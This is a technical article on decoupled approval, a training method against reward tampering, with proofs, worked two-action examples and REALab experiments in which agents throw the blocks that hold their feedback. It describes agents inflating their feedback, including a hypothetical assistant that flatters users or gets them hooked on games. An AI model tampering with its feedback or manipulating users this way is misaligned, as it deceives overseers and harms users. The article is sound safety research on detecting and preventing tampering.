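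The decoupling comes from work on corrupted rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They model this with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. They prove that no agent can learn the task if the corruption function could be anything.

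The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ in the mirror world. The mirror world's corruption function reverses this change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Its true rewards over $t$ steps in the two worlds therefore add up to $t$. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy for that world. For the world in which a policy can have the largest regret, any agent's regrets in that world and its mirror add up to this largest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of it or more. The robot can't avoid this by staying out of the shower and baking cakes, because it can't tell whether the cake reading is the false one.

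Learning therefore needs some assumption about corruption. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* assumes a limit on the number of corrupt states, but this isn't enough for an ordinary agent, which learns the reward of a state only by being in it. The robot would never receive a reading that contradicts the shower's false one. The paper proposes decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can receive information about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen about the reward for showering. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, a majority vote among readings about the shower from more than $2q$ different states gives its true reward.

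Uesato and colleagues' agent asks for feedback on a different action in its current state, rather than in a randomly chosen state, so the supervisor's effort goes to situations the agent meets. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared a draft of the work, they described the algorithm as closely related to both approval direction and counterfactual oracles. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, whose scored answers nobody can use, a decoupled agent does useful work at every step while it collects scores for other actions.

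### A decision process with corruptible feedback

To state what decoupling guarantees, Kumar and colleagues extend the earlier model into the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. They observe that reward normally both defines how well a policy performs the task and trains the policy. One number can fill both roles if nothing interferes with it, but otherwise the roles must be separated. The task designer specifies a true reward function $r$, which no action can alter and which is used only for evaluation. The agent designer chooses a feedback function $\delta$ for training, and this feedback passes through a world that the agent can influence.

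Formally, the process is a tuple $(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, \mathcal D, \mathcal K, p, f, r, \gamma, c)$. It contains the states, actions and discount factor of an ordinary decision process, along with a distribution $p$ over starting states and a rule $f$ for how actions change the state. The additions are a set $\mathcal K$ of queries the agent may submit, a set $\mathcal D$ of possible feedback, and a corruption function $c$. Each step runs as follows:

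1. In state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$.
2. The supervisor's true feedback is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$.
3. The world moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$, which depends on the action.
4. The agent receives $\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$, which may differ from the true feedback.

Corruption depends on the new state, which the action helps determine, so an action can distort feedback that arrives in the same step. This happens, for example, when the assistant flatters its user just before the rating form opens. The tuple omits the feedback function $\delta$ because it is part of the agent's design, not the environment.

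For the personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues include the user's state of mind in the state of the world. The true reward is the user's satisfaction according to the preferences they would have had without manipulation, and the corruption function accounts for the difference between those preferences and what the user reports. An ordinary agent's query is always the action it takes. But the set of queries includes every action, so an agent can also ask for feedback on an action it is not taking.

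In decoupled approval, each query is an action $k$, and $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's approval of that action in state $s$. Training on approval is myopic. Approval must rank actions correctly, so that $\delta(s,a_1) > \delta(s,a_2)$ whenever the supervisor prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$, but it need not estimate total future reward.

Uesato and colleagues then assume that corruption is additive and query-independent:

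$$c(s,k,d) = d + c_s$$

Each state $s$ has a fixed offset $c_s$ that is added to any feedback the agent receives there. The standard example is a button that adds points to the score. The offset may depend on the action the agent took, since that action affects which state it reaches, but not on which action it asked for feedback on.

### Aligned updates and aligned convergence

Uesato and colleagues define incentives as properties of the learning algorithm, so they don't have to say what the agent wants. An algorithm has *aligned convergence incentives*, which concern only the end of training, if its policies converge with probability one to a policy that maximizes true approval in every state.

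*Aligned update incentives* concern each step along the way. Let $\bar R(\theta)$ be the average true approval, in a given state, of actions drawn from the policy with parameters $\theta$. The condition is that, for every state $s$ and every step $t$,

$$\bar R\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t, s]\big) \geq \bar R(\theta_t)$$

In words, if the parameters moved by exactly their average update, true approval would not fall. A particular update may still lower it. Both definitions measure success by $\delta$, the uncorrupted approval, so an algorithm can't satisfy them by inflating the numbers it receives.

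Myopic training on approval fails these tests if the agent always asks for feedback on the action it takes. This training favours the action that maximizes $\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{S_{t+1}} \mid s,a]$, the true approval plus the expected offset. Suppose the supervisor prefers the best action to a tampering action by a margin $g$, and tampering raises the chance of reaching a state with offset $L$ by $D$. Uesato and colleagues show that training favours tampering when $L > g/D$. If $g$ is 1 and $D$ is only five percentage points, this happens when the offset is above 20.

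### The algorithm and its proof

The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval changes one line of the usual algorithm:

1. Initialize the policy parameters $\theta$.
2. Observe the current state $s$.
3. Draw a taken action $a$ and a query action $k$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$, independently of each other.
4. Carry out $a$. The world moves to $s'$, and the observed approval $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$ arrives.
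5. Update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \tilde d \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ and return to line 2.

Setting $k = a$ in line 3 would give ordinary policy-gradient training on approval. When $k$ and $a$ are drawn separately, the update contains no gradient for the taken action $a$, and $a$ can affect training only by changing the offset $c_{s'}$ inside $\tilde d$.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with a slower design, in which the agent sends its supervisor a description of each proposed action and waits for the score before acting. The action cannot corrupt its own score, because the score already exists. Decoupled approval gives much the same protection without the wait, by making the action under review independent of the action that might corrupt the review.

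Their central proposition is that, under additive query-independent corruption, the expected update is identical to the one that ordinary approval training would produce if there were no corruption at all. The proof substitutes $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$ for $\tilde d$ and splits the average update into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde d \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

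The first term is the update without corruption. In the second, $c_{s'}$ depends on the taken action and on chance events in the world, while the gradient depends only on the query action. Given the current policy and state, the two actions are independent, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

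The last factor, the expected score (statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability its score), is always zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The middle step holds because the gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one. The corruption term therefore vanishes, however large the offsets are. If the agent instead asks for feedback on the action it took, the offset and the gradient both depend on that action, so the expectation does not factor and the corruption stays in the update.

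The independence in this proof is conditional on the current policy, a detail that causes trouble for the Q-learning version of the method.

The proposition does not establish aligned update incentives for every policy, because a step in the right direction can be long enough to overshoot. Uesato and colleagues prove these incentives for a policy that mixes two fixed policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, where training adjusts only the weight on each. The expected update shifts weight toward the policy with the higher true approval, and any such shift is an improvement, so it cannot overshoot. For convergence, they need average approval to be a concave function of the parameters, so that following its gradient leads to the global maximum. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, and for them the proposition guarantees only the direction of the expected update.

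### Two actions and a bonus of ten

In the paper's smallest example, the agent chooses between a good action with true approval 1 and a bad action with true approval 0. The bad action, which can be thought of as pressing the button, leads to a state that adds 10 to any feedback.

Let $p$ be the probability of the good action, and let the policy's only parameter be the logit $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rises with $p$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for the good action and $-p$ for the bad one. When $p = 0.5$, these gradients are +0.5 and −0.5, and each of the four combinations of taken and query action occurs a quarter of the time. The set-up comes from the paper, and the updates below are calculated from it, omitting the step size $\alpha$.

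| Taken action | Query action | True approval | Observed feedback | Change in $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Good | Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 1 | 11 | +5.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 10 | −5 |

If an agent always asks about the action it took, only the top and bottom rows occur, each half the time. Its expected update is $(0.5 - 5)/2 = -2.25$, so training makes the good action less likely. For the decoupled agent, all four rows are equally likely, and the expected update is $(0.5 + 0 + 5.5 - 5)/4 = +0.25$. The bonus of 10 adds 5 to the update when the agent asks about the good action and subtracts 5 when it asks about the bad one. These effects cancel, so the expected update is the same as it would be without the button.

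The same holds for every policy that still takes both actions. On average, ordinary training lowers $z$ by $9p(1-p)$ and decoupled training raises it by $p(1-p)$. The policy in this example is a mixture of two fixed policies, "always good" and "always bad", so the proof of aligned update incentives applies to it in full.

Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times on this example from random starting preferences, with a bonus in the objective for keeping the policy varied. Decoupled training favoured the good action on more than 80 per cent of steps in 95 of its runs, and ordinary approval training did so in none. They attribute the failures of decoupled training to very unfavourable starting points, from which the agent explored too little to learn. The expected update explains part of this, since $p(1-p)$ is tiny when $p$ is near zero. At $p = 0.01$ it is about a twenty-fifth of its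 value at $p = 0.5$. The example was built to satisfy the algebra's assumption, so these runs can only confirm the algebra under that assumption.

The agent in this example takes the bad action many times before it learns not to. Shah points out that this is acceptable if each act of tampering does little harm, or if the environment resets after every episode, but not if a single act can do irreversible damage. An assistant that explores by overwriting its reward function's source code gets no reinforcement for it, but the code is still lost. He thinks systems that reason about their actions, instead of learning mainly by trial and error, could benefit earlier, because without an incentive to tamper they might never try it.

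### The price in noise

The bonus cancels only on average. A single step moves the decoupled agent's logit by −5, 0, +0.5 or +5.5, while the useful signal is 0.25. These updates have a standard deviation of about 3.7, compared with 0.25 without corruption. With the policy held fixed, the agent would have to average 221 updates to bring the standard error down to the size of the signal, whereas one update is enough without corruption.

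Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise somewhat. At even odds, the observed feedback averages 5.5. Subtracting this average from every feedback value leaves the expected update at 0.25, because a constant multiplied by the score function also averages to zero. The standard deviation drops to 2.5 and the number of updates needed to 100. The remaining noise comes from whether the agent tampered on that step, which a constant baseline can't account for.

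A baseline that depends on the new state could track how feedback differs between states. In an ordinary policy gradient, such a baseline would bias the update, because the new state depends on the same action whose probability the update changes. In decoupled training, the query is independent of the new state, so the baseline adds no bias. In the example, subtracting the average feedback for each new state (0.5 after the good action and 10.5 after the bad one) makes all four updates exactly +0.25. A real learner would have to estimate these averages from experience, which is possible only if it can observe the relevant difference between the states.

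Noise is also the biggest problem when the agent tampers most often. If it takes the bad action nine times in ten, the expected update is 0.09 with a standard deviation of about 3.1. Without a baseline, it would take roughly 1,200 updates to bring the error down to the size of the expected update. In real use, a person may have to answer each query, so the number of updates affects the cost.

### When tampering favours its own query

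Uesato and colleagues think additive query-independent corruption is too strong an assumption for many real settings. They worry mainly about what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the observed feedback specifically for queries about themselves.

A short derivation, which goes beyond the paper, shows what happens to the two-action example when the assumption fails. Let $G$ and $B$ be the average observed feedback on queries about the good and the bad action. The agent asks about the good action with probability $p$, which moves $z$ by $(1-p)G$ on average, and about the bad one with probability $1-p$, which moves it by $-pB$. The expected update is therefore

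$$p(1-p)(G - B)$$

Training favours the good action whenever $G$ exceeds $B$, whatever form the tampering takes.

| Training method and effect of tampering | $G - B$ | Expected update at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adds 10 | −9 | −2.25 |
| Decoupled, adds 10 to every query | 1 | +0.25 |
| Decoupled, adds 10 but the scale stops at 10 | $p$ | +0.125 |
| Decoupled, adds 10 only to queries about the bad action | $1 - 10(1-p)$ | −1 |

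The capped scale breaks the assumption, but learning still goes in the right direction. It only slows down, because every query scores 10 after tampering and those steps carry no information.

The self-aggrandizing case is different. The bonus now arrives only when the agent both takes the bad action and asks about it, so queries about the bad action receive an average of $10(1-p)$. The expected update is

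$$p(1-p)\,[1 - 10(1-p)]$$

This turns negative once the probability of tampering, $1-p$, exceeds 10 per cent. Above that point, training on average makes tampering more likely, so the agent more often takes the bad action and asks about it at the same time, which speeds up the process. Below it, training drives tampering toward zero. Decoupling still helps, because ordinary training would reinforce this kind of tampering however rare it was, but its guarantee is no longer unconditional and now depends on how likely the agent is to tamper when training starts.

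Uesato and colleagues similarly conjecture that update incentives might stay aligned with high probability if the agent selects self-aggrandizing actions rarely enough at each step, but they leave the proof to later work. The example supports the conjecture. In it, the probability of selecting such an action must stay below the supervisor's margin of preference divided by the bonus, so a bonus of 100 would lower the limit to 1 per cent. A designer will seldom know the size of the bonus in advance, and random updates can push a policy above the limit even if it starts below it.

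Corruption that persists can be worse, because it can raise the ratings of some actions more than others. If the personal assistant has made its user generous with all ratings, the offset is roughly the same for every query, and decoupling cancels it. But suppose it has got the user hooked on addictive games, so that any suggestion of a game now earns 10 extra points, whichever action the assistant is taking at the time of the query. If games are the bad action in the example, $G - B$ is −9, as in ordinary training, and decoupling gives no protection. Myopic training gives the assistant no credit for hooking the user, but once the user is hooked, it reinforces every further suggestion of a game.

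### What the supervisor must provide

Decoupled approval requires less of the supervisor than penalizing tampering does. Shah considers the requirement fairly weak because, when the assistant asks about rewriting the ratings file, the user only has to see that this doesn't help with the work, not that it would corrupt the training data. Uesato and colleagues call such a supervisor tampering-agnostic, and consider this important because nobody can expect to recognize every form of tampering a capable agent might find.

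The theory makes the strong assumption that the supervisor understands the environment well enough that choosing the most approved action at every step also maximizes the true long-term return. The supervisor has to give credit on Monday for a reminder that will save the user trouble on Thursday, and has to foresee when an action that looks helpful will cause damage a week later. Any error in approval directly affects the policy, because the proof removes only the offset and leaves $\delta$ unchanged.

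The right score also depends on the agent's abilities. Suppose a household robot could start a difficult repair that an expert would complete but the robot will probably botch. A supervisor who assumes the repair will be done perfectly will approve, and the robot will learn to start repairs it can't finish. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that approval should ideally reflect what the agent's current policy will do next, so it should change as the agent learns. They expect people to find this an unnatural way to give feedback.

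Decoupling also makes approval harder to give, because the supervisor must often judge actions that the agent never takes, and has to predict their results instead of observing them. This is hardest for small physical movements. Few people could say whether a robot should apply slightly more torque to its elbow, but many could say whether it should pick up the cup. Larger actions are easier to judge, but they also make decoupling more necessary, because a single action may set off a long chain of movements that ends at the feedback mechanism, leaving more room for tampering within one step.

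The number of judgements may be manageable. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier approval-based systems that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple three-dimensional Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But decoupled approval would need more feedback than this comparison suggests, because it must also average out any noise that tampering adds.

For tasks that a person can't judge unaided, Uesato and colleagues suggest assisting the supervisor through amplification or debate. In amplification, the supervisor uses the trained agent as an assistant. In debate, the designers structure the task so that it is easier to judge. Either might make approval more accurate, but the supervisor would still have to read a description of the queried action, and a sufficiently capable agent might find actions whose descriptions mislead or manipulate the reader. The query could then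 produce false approval even if the agent never carried out the action.

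## Decoupled Q-learning: how tampering can return through the changing policy

In decoupled policy-gradient training, the effect of tampering cancels because the taken and query actions are independent given the current policy. This independence is enough when each update uses only feedback gathered under that policy. Q-learning instead averages feedback over many updates while the policy changes. Uesato and colleagues found that a Q-learner can then learn to tamper even though it draws its two actions separately at every step. They show this with the same two-action example, where the true approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, and taking the bad action adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives.

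### How the average goes wrong

The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,k)$ of the approval for each action $k$ in each state $s$. When an answer $\tilde d$ arrives, it moves the estimate for the queried action toward that answer:

$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde d$$

Ordinary Q-learning would add the discounted value of the next state to $\tilde d$, but training on approval is myopic, so the update omits that term. For both the taken action and the query action, the learner usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks one at random.

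While the policy stays the same, tampering adds the same average bonus to the feedback on either query, and the good action's average feedback is higher by 1. Suppose training has two equally long periods. In the first, the policy picks the good action with probability 0.9, so the agent tampers on a tenth of its steps and the average bonus is 1. In the second, it picks the good action with probability 0.1, and the average bonus is 9.

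| | Average feedback on the good action | Average feedback on the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 2 | 1 |
| Second period | 10 | 9 |
| All answers pooled | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Pooled, each answer weighted by 1 / query probability | 6 | 5 |

These figures are arithmetic on the example, not measurements. The good action leads in both periods but is 5.4 behind in the pooled average. Nine-tenths of the queries about it come from the period with little tampering, while nine-tenths of the queries about the bad action come from the period with a lot. No query causes any of the corruption. The policy drives both what the agent asks and what it does, so over the whole of training the two are correlated. Uesato and colleagues call this confounding. (*Policy confounding* has another meaning in *Bad Habits* (2023), where an agent picks up spurious correlations from the trajectories it usually follows.)

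The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which also occurs in online marketing. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which an algorithm sent more visitors to whichever of two messages had the better running average. It settled on message A, although message B did better on most days. Visitors' responses in that test shifted over time for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, whereas the decoupled Q-learner causes the shifts itself by tampering more in some periods than in others.

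To see how the agent gets stuck, suppose both estimates are at 5 and it picks the bad action nine times in ten. Ignoring the step size, the estimate for the good action rises by $0.1 \times (10 - 5) = 0.5$ per step on average, and the estimate for the bad action by $0.9 \times (9 - 5) = 3.6$. If the policy then switches to the good action, tampering becomes rare and both estimates are too high. The good action's estimate now falls by 2.7 per step and the bad action's by only 0.4, so the policy soon switches back. The paper's plots show this pattern, with the good action's estimate climbing slowly until it overtakes the bad action's, then dropping suddenly. The bad action's estimate is higher on almost every step.

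### Giving rare queries more weight

The remedy is to make the learning rate larger for actions that the agent seldom asks about. If $M_t(s)$ counts the agent's visits to state $s$ and $\pi_K$ is the policy that chooses queries, the corrected rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M_t(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)}$$

The uncorrected version leaves out $\pi_K(k \mid s)$. When the update includes this term, the estimate for an action that comes up a tenth as often moves ten times as far per answer, so on average all the estimates move toward their feedback at the same rate. This is a form of importance sampling, which reweights data to correct for how often each kind was sampled. In the calculation above, with the correction, the estimates for the good and bad actions would rise by 5 and 4 while the agent tampers, and fall by 3 and 4 after it switches. The good action's estimate gains 1 on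 the bad action's in both cases.

Dividing by a very small probability could push the learning rate above 1, making the estimate overshoot the feedback. The algorithm prevents this by keeping the exploration rate for queries at or above $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ times the number of actions. With two actions and $\alpha_{\text{init}} = 0.05$, at least one query in ten is random, so each action has at least a 5 per cent chance of being queried. The exploration rate for taken actions has no minimum and shrinks as $1/M_t(s)$. The agent can therefore keep asking about tampering long after it has almost stopped tampering.

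The correction makes learning noisier. An answer about an action with a 5 per cent chance moves its estimate 19 times as far as an answer about one with a 95 per cent chance. Fiez and colleagues use the same inverse weighting to remove Simpson's paradox, and warn that the variance can become very large when some probabilities are small. *Unsupervised Basis Function Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already weighted value updates this way for a different reason, so that rare exploration would not slow learning.

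Policy gradients need no added correction on fresh data. In the two-action example, the gradient of the log-probability is larger for whichever action the agent asks about less often, which makes up for the smaller number of queries about that action.

### What the two propositions establish

Uesato and colleagues prove one result about each update and one about the end of training, both for additive query-independent corruption. For the first, write $\beta$ for the average learning rate $\alpha_{\text{init}}/M_t(s)$ and $\bar c$ for the expected offset, given everything that has happened so far. The estimate for action $k$ then changes on average by

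$$\beta\,\big(\delta(s,k) + \bar c - Q_t(s,k)\big)$$

Both $\beta$ and $\bar c$ are the same for every action. Subtracting this expression for action $k_2$ from the one for $k_1$ removes the offset:

$$\beta\,(g_\delta - g_Q)$$

Here $g_\delta$ is the true approval of $k_1$ minus that of $k_2$, and $g_Q$ is the same difference in the learner's current estimates. If the supervisor prefers $k_1$ and the learner does not yet rank it higher, the expression is positive, so the estimate for $k_1$ rises relative to that for $k_2$ on average. This result is Proposition 9, the Q-learning counterpart of aligned update incentives. Without the correction, $\beta$ would be multiplied by each action's own query probability, and the offset would no longer cancel. It would favour whichever action the agent currently asks about most, which is the tampering action while the agent is mostly tampering.

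Proposition 10 states that, with probability one, the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference in true approval:

$$g_Q - g_\delta \to 0$$

The estimates may all be too high by the same amount, but their ranking ends up correct, and the policy depends only on the ranking.

The proof tracks this gap across visits to the state. Each visit shrinks the gap by the fraction $\beta$ and adds noise. The offset enters only through the noise, multiplied by the difference between the two actions' learning rates. That difference is zero on average and independent of the offset, so the noise has mean zero. The step sizes $\beta$ sum to infinity over visits, so the effect of poor initial estimates fades. Their squares have a finite sum, which makes the effect of the noise vanish. The floor on query probabilities keeps the variance bounded. The result then follows from a 1993 theorem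 by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, which also proves that ordinary Q-learning converges.

The step-size argument works only for states that the agent keeps revisiting. The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. With neural networks instead of a table, the correction reduced tampering, but the agent still tampered more than one trained on secure rewards.

### A hundred runs and their starting points

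Uesato and colleagues ran three versions of Q-learning 100 times each on the two-action example. They drew the starting estimates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and counted the steps on which the good action had the higher estimate.

| Version | Runs that favoured the good action on over 80% of steps |
|---|---|
| Decoupled, with the correction | 98% |
| Decoupled, without the correction | 15% |
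| Ordinary approval Q-learning | 0% |

Even the two weaker runs of the corrected version favoured the good action more than half the time. Individual runs settled on one action or the other, so the 15 per cent reflects how often the uncorrected learner settled on the good action by luck.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting estimates. When the researchers set them to 0 for the good action and −1 for the bad one, the uncorrected learner could settle on the good action, while ordinary approval Q-learning went straight to tampering. A decoupled agent gets an inflated answer about the bad action only when it asks about that action and takes it on the same step, which is rare if the initial policy seldom tampers. Uesato and colleagues think this could help in many real tasks, since designers may build in checks that make tampering unlikely at the start.

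The 100 runs suggest that this protection is weak. Both starting estimates came from the same distribution, so the good action must have started with the higher estimate in about half the runs, yet only 15 ended well. One likely reason is that the estimates also have to start low enough. If the good action starts at 4 and the bad one at 3, untampered feedback near 1 pulls the good action's estimate down until the agent switches to tampering.

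Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in an agent that sends no queries. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so a learner with a discount factor of zero should always defect. If past and present moves were unrelated, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats its last move usually gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, which makes cooperation look better than it is. Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs.

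This happened only from an artificial starting point, with a made-up first memory and a fixed first state, but it persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. They eliminated it by rotating several learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner acted in a situation another had left behind.

### The same feedback, but different behaviour

The corrected and uncorrected learners have the same feedback function and environment, but usually end up with different policies. Uesato and colleagues conclude that the feedback an algorithm is supposed to maximize does not determine what the algorithm reinforces. They therefore analyse the learning algorithm as a random process, using the update rule to work out how the estimates move on average and where they settle.

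This shows a limit of causal influence diagrams. A one-step diagram has no path from the query to the offset, which correctly implies that a policy gains nothing by asking about tampering. But the diagram describes what an optimal policy would gain, and the uncorrected learner often fails to reach that policy. Uesato and colleagues regard diagrams and analysis of the update rule as complementary, since a diagram can suggest a design and analyzing the update rule shows whether the algorithm implements it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) is consistent with this. It finds that when a supervisor sometimes overrides an agent's actions, some algorithms ignore the overrides and others learn to avoid them, even with the same reward.

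### Replay, pooled data and outer loops

Uesato and colleagues list common techniques that make it harder to tell what an algorithm optimizes, including reweighted losses and optimizers that work on different timescales. The applications to decoupled approval below are inferences from the method's proof, and the numbers are again calculated from the two-action example.

Replay, in which a learner stores old data and trains on it again, directly recreates the two-period problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that language-model training still relies overwhelmingly on fresh responses, which are discarded after a few updates. Newer systems keep them longer. *ReFlow* (2026) reuses stored responses across training iterations to save computation, and *Buffer Matters* (2026) warns that samples stored at different times may come from quite different policies,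 which makes training less stable.

Suppose a decoupled policy-gradient learner is now equally likely to tamper or take the good action, and it replays answers from the second period, when it mostly tampered. Its expected update is −3.55, compared with +0.25 on fresh data, so replay trains it to tamper. Multiplying each answer by the query's current probability and dividing by its probability when the answer was collected restores the update to exactly +0.25. But this ratio is 5 for the good action, and if the designer caps it at 2 to limit the noise, the update is −1.25 and replay again trains the learner to tamper.

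Language-model training already faces this trade-off. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) explains that the variance of such ratios can grow rapidly over long responses, and that hard clipping stabilizes training but discards useful signal. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) notes that most methods correct each token separately, although the theory requires a ratio that covers all the tokens so far. A designer who adds decoupling to such a system can't assume that its existing correction will make the effects of tampering cancel out.

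*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replays the responses whose scores differ most from a baseline. In a decoupled learner, tampering could affect which responses are replayed. The proof does not cover this, so selective replay needs a separate check, though the learner might still behave well. A reward model fitted to ratings from several versions of a policy also averages over those versions. If it learned only the average rating for each action across the two periods, it would score the good action at 2.8 and the bad one at 8.2.

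An outer loop that selects between policies can undo decoupling altogether if it ranks them by observed approval. A policy that always tampers observes approval of 10 at every step, while one that never tampers observes 1, so the loop keeps the tampering policy even if each learner separates its queries from its actions.

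## The REALab experiments: a 3D world where the feedback can be moved

The proofs for decoupled approval assume that tampering shifts the feedback on every query by the same amount, and the convergence proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent's value estimates are stored in a table instead of a neural network. Uesato and colleagues tested the method without these assumptions by training neural-network agents in a simulated 3D world where an agent can push, carry and throw the objects that hold its feedback.

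### Two blocks and the distance between them

REALab, the platform that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering, delivers feedback to the agent only through objects in the simulated world. The feedback function writes its output to a register, an object that stores a number as a physical property, and the agent learns from whatever number the register shows. In most simulators, nothing in the simulation can affect the channel that delivers reward.

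In these experiments, a register consists of a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them encodes the number. If the agent disturbs the offset block, the reading is wrong at the next time step, while disturbing the base block makes all later readings wrong too. The agent's queries also pass through a register before reaching the feedback function.

The researchers can see both the number the feedback function produced and the number the agent read. Noise in the simulated physics makes the two numbers differ slightly even when nobody touches the blocks. If the difference exceeds 10.0 at any point in an episode, the researchers count that episode as tampering. They do so regardless of why the blocks moved, so an episode counts even if the agent bumped into a register by accident on its way to something else.

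### Apples, a locked door and a simulated supervisor

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent has a first-person view and a fixed amount of time to collect apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. A return of 15 means the agent collected the large apple and five small ones.

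Uesato and colleagues trained an agent on the true rewards, which never passed through a register. They used its Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term value of each action, as the supervisor. Nothing in this network's training penalized moving a register. The approval for a queried action was its estimated value minus the average estimate for all available actions. These estimates already include later rewards, so the other agents could train on approval with a discount factor of zero.

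The agent with secure rewards also serves as a reference because it gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its tampering rate shows how often a competent agent disturbs them by accident. The standard agent maximizes discounted rewards as read from the register. The approval and decoupled agents are both myopic, but the approval agents always ask about the action they take, while the decoupled agents sample the action they ask about separately from the one they take.

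The Q-learning agents build on R2D2, a system that replays stored experience. The policy-gradient agents use PPO, a common variant that limits how far each update can move the policy. Most agents trained for eight hours, about 100 million environment steps, while the standard agents trained for 24 hours. After training, the researchers measured each agent over 5,000 episodes. The results are averages over two training runs with different random seeds.

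| Agent | Learns from | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward read from the register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | Approval of the taken action | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | Approval of a separate query | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | Approval of a separate query | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | Approval of the taken action | 18% | 13.4 |
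| Decoupled policy gradient | Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure-feedback reference | True reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent learned to tamper with its feedback instead of collecting apples. It collected almost none, yet the returns it observed were on a scale roughly 300 times the reference agent's. Uesato and colleagues think returns this large made its training unstable. Its tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points across three seeds, compared with less than 3 points for the other agents.

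### What myopia does and what decoupling adds

Myopic training on approval accounts for most of the improvement. Among the Q-learning agents, it reduced tampering from 78 to 26 per cent of episodes, and decoupling with the correction for rare queries reduced it to 12. The reference agent disturbs the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes without any incentive, so the excess over 6 per cent is a better measure. It fell from 72 points to 20 with myopic approval and to 6 with decoupling. For policy gradients, decoupling removed the entire 12-point excess.

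The agents' behaviour fits the theory. The myopic approval agent gathered apples as intended until its route brought it near a register. It then threw the register, which immediately raised its feedback, and went back to the task. It did not go out of its way to find registers, because a detour earns nothing at the step where it begins. The decoupled Q-learning agent passed the same registers and mostly ignored them.

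How much decoupling adds therefore depends on where the registers are. If they were all far from the route to the apples, a myopic agent would rarely reach one, and there would be little tampering left for decoupling to remove. Actions in REALab are also small movements, so reaching a register usually takes many steps. This probably makes myopia look closer to sufficient than it would be in a system with larger actions.

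Myopia may also not be the only cause of the first large drop. The approval agent has a shorter horizon than the standard agent, but it also receives a score at every step from a network already trained on the task, instead of occasional rewards for apples. This more informative feedback may explain some of the improvement. Uesato and colleagues did not test decoupling with a long horizon, so the results show only what it adds to an agent that is already myopic.

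For policy gradients, decoupling had no clear effect on how well the agent did the task. The difference between the returns of 13.4 and 13.7 is small compared with the variation between seeds, which was up to 1. An agent that throws a register and then carries on collecting apples loses little return. The evidence for decoupling in Unlock Door is the tampering rate, which fell from 18 to 6 per cent, a change well outside the reported variation.

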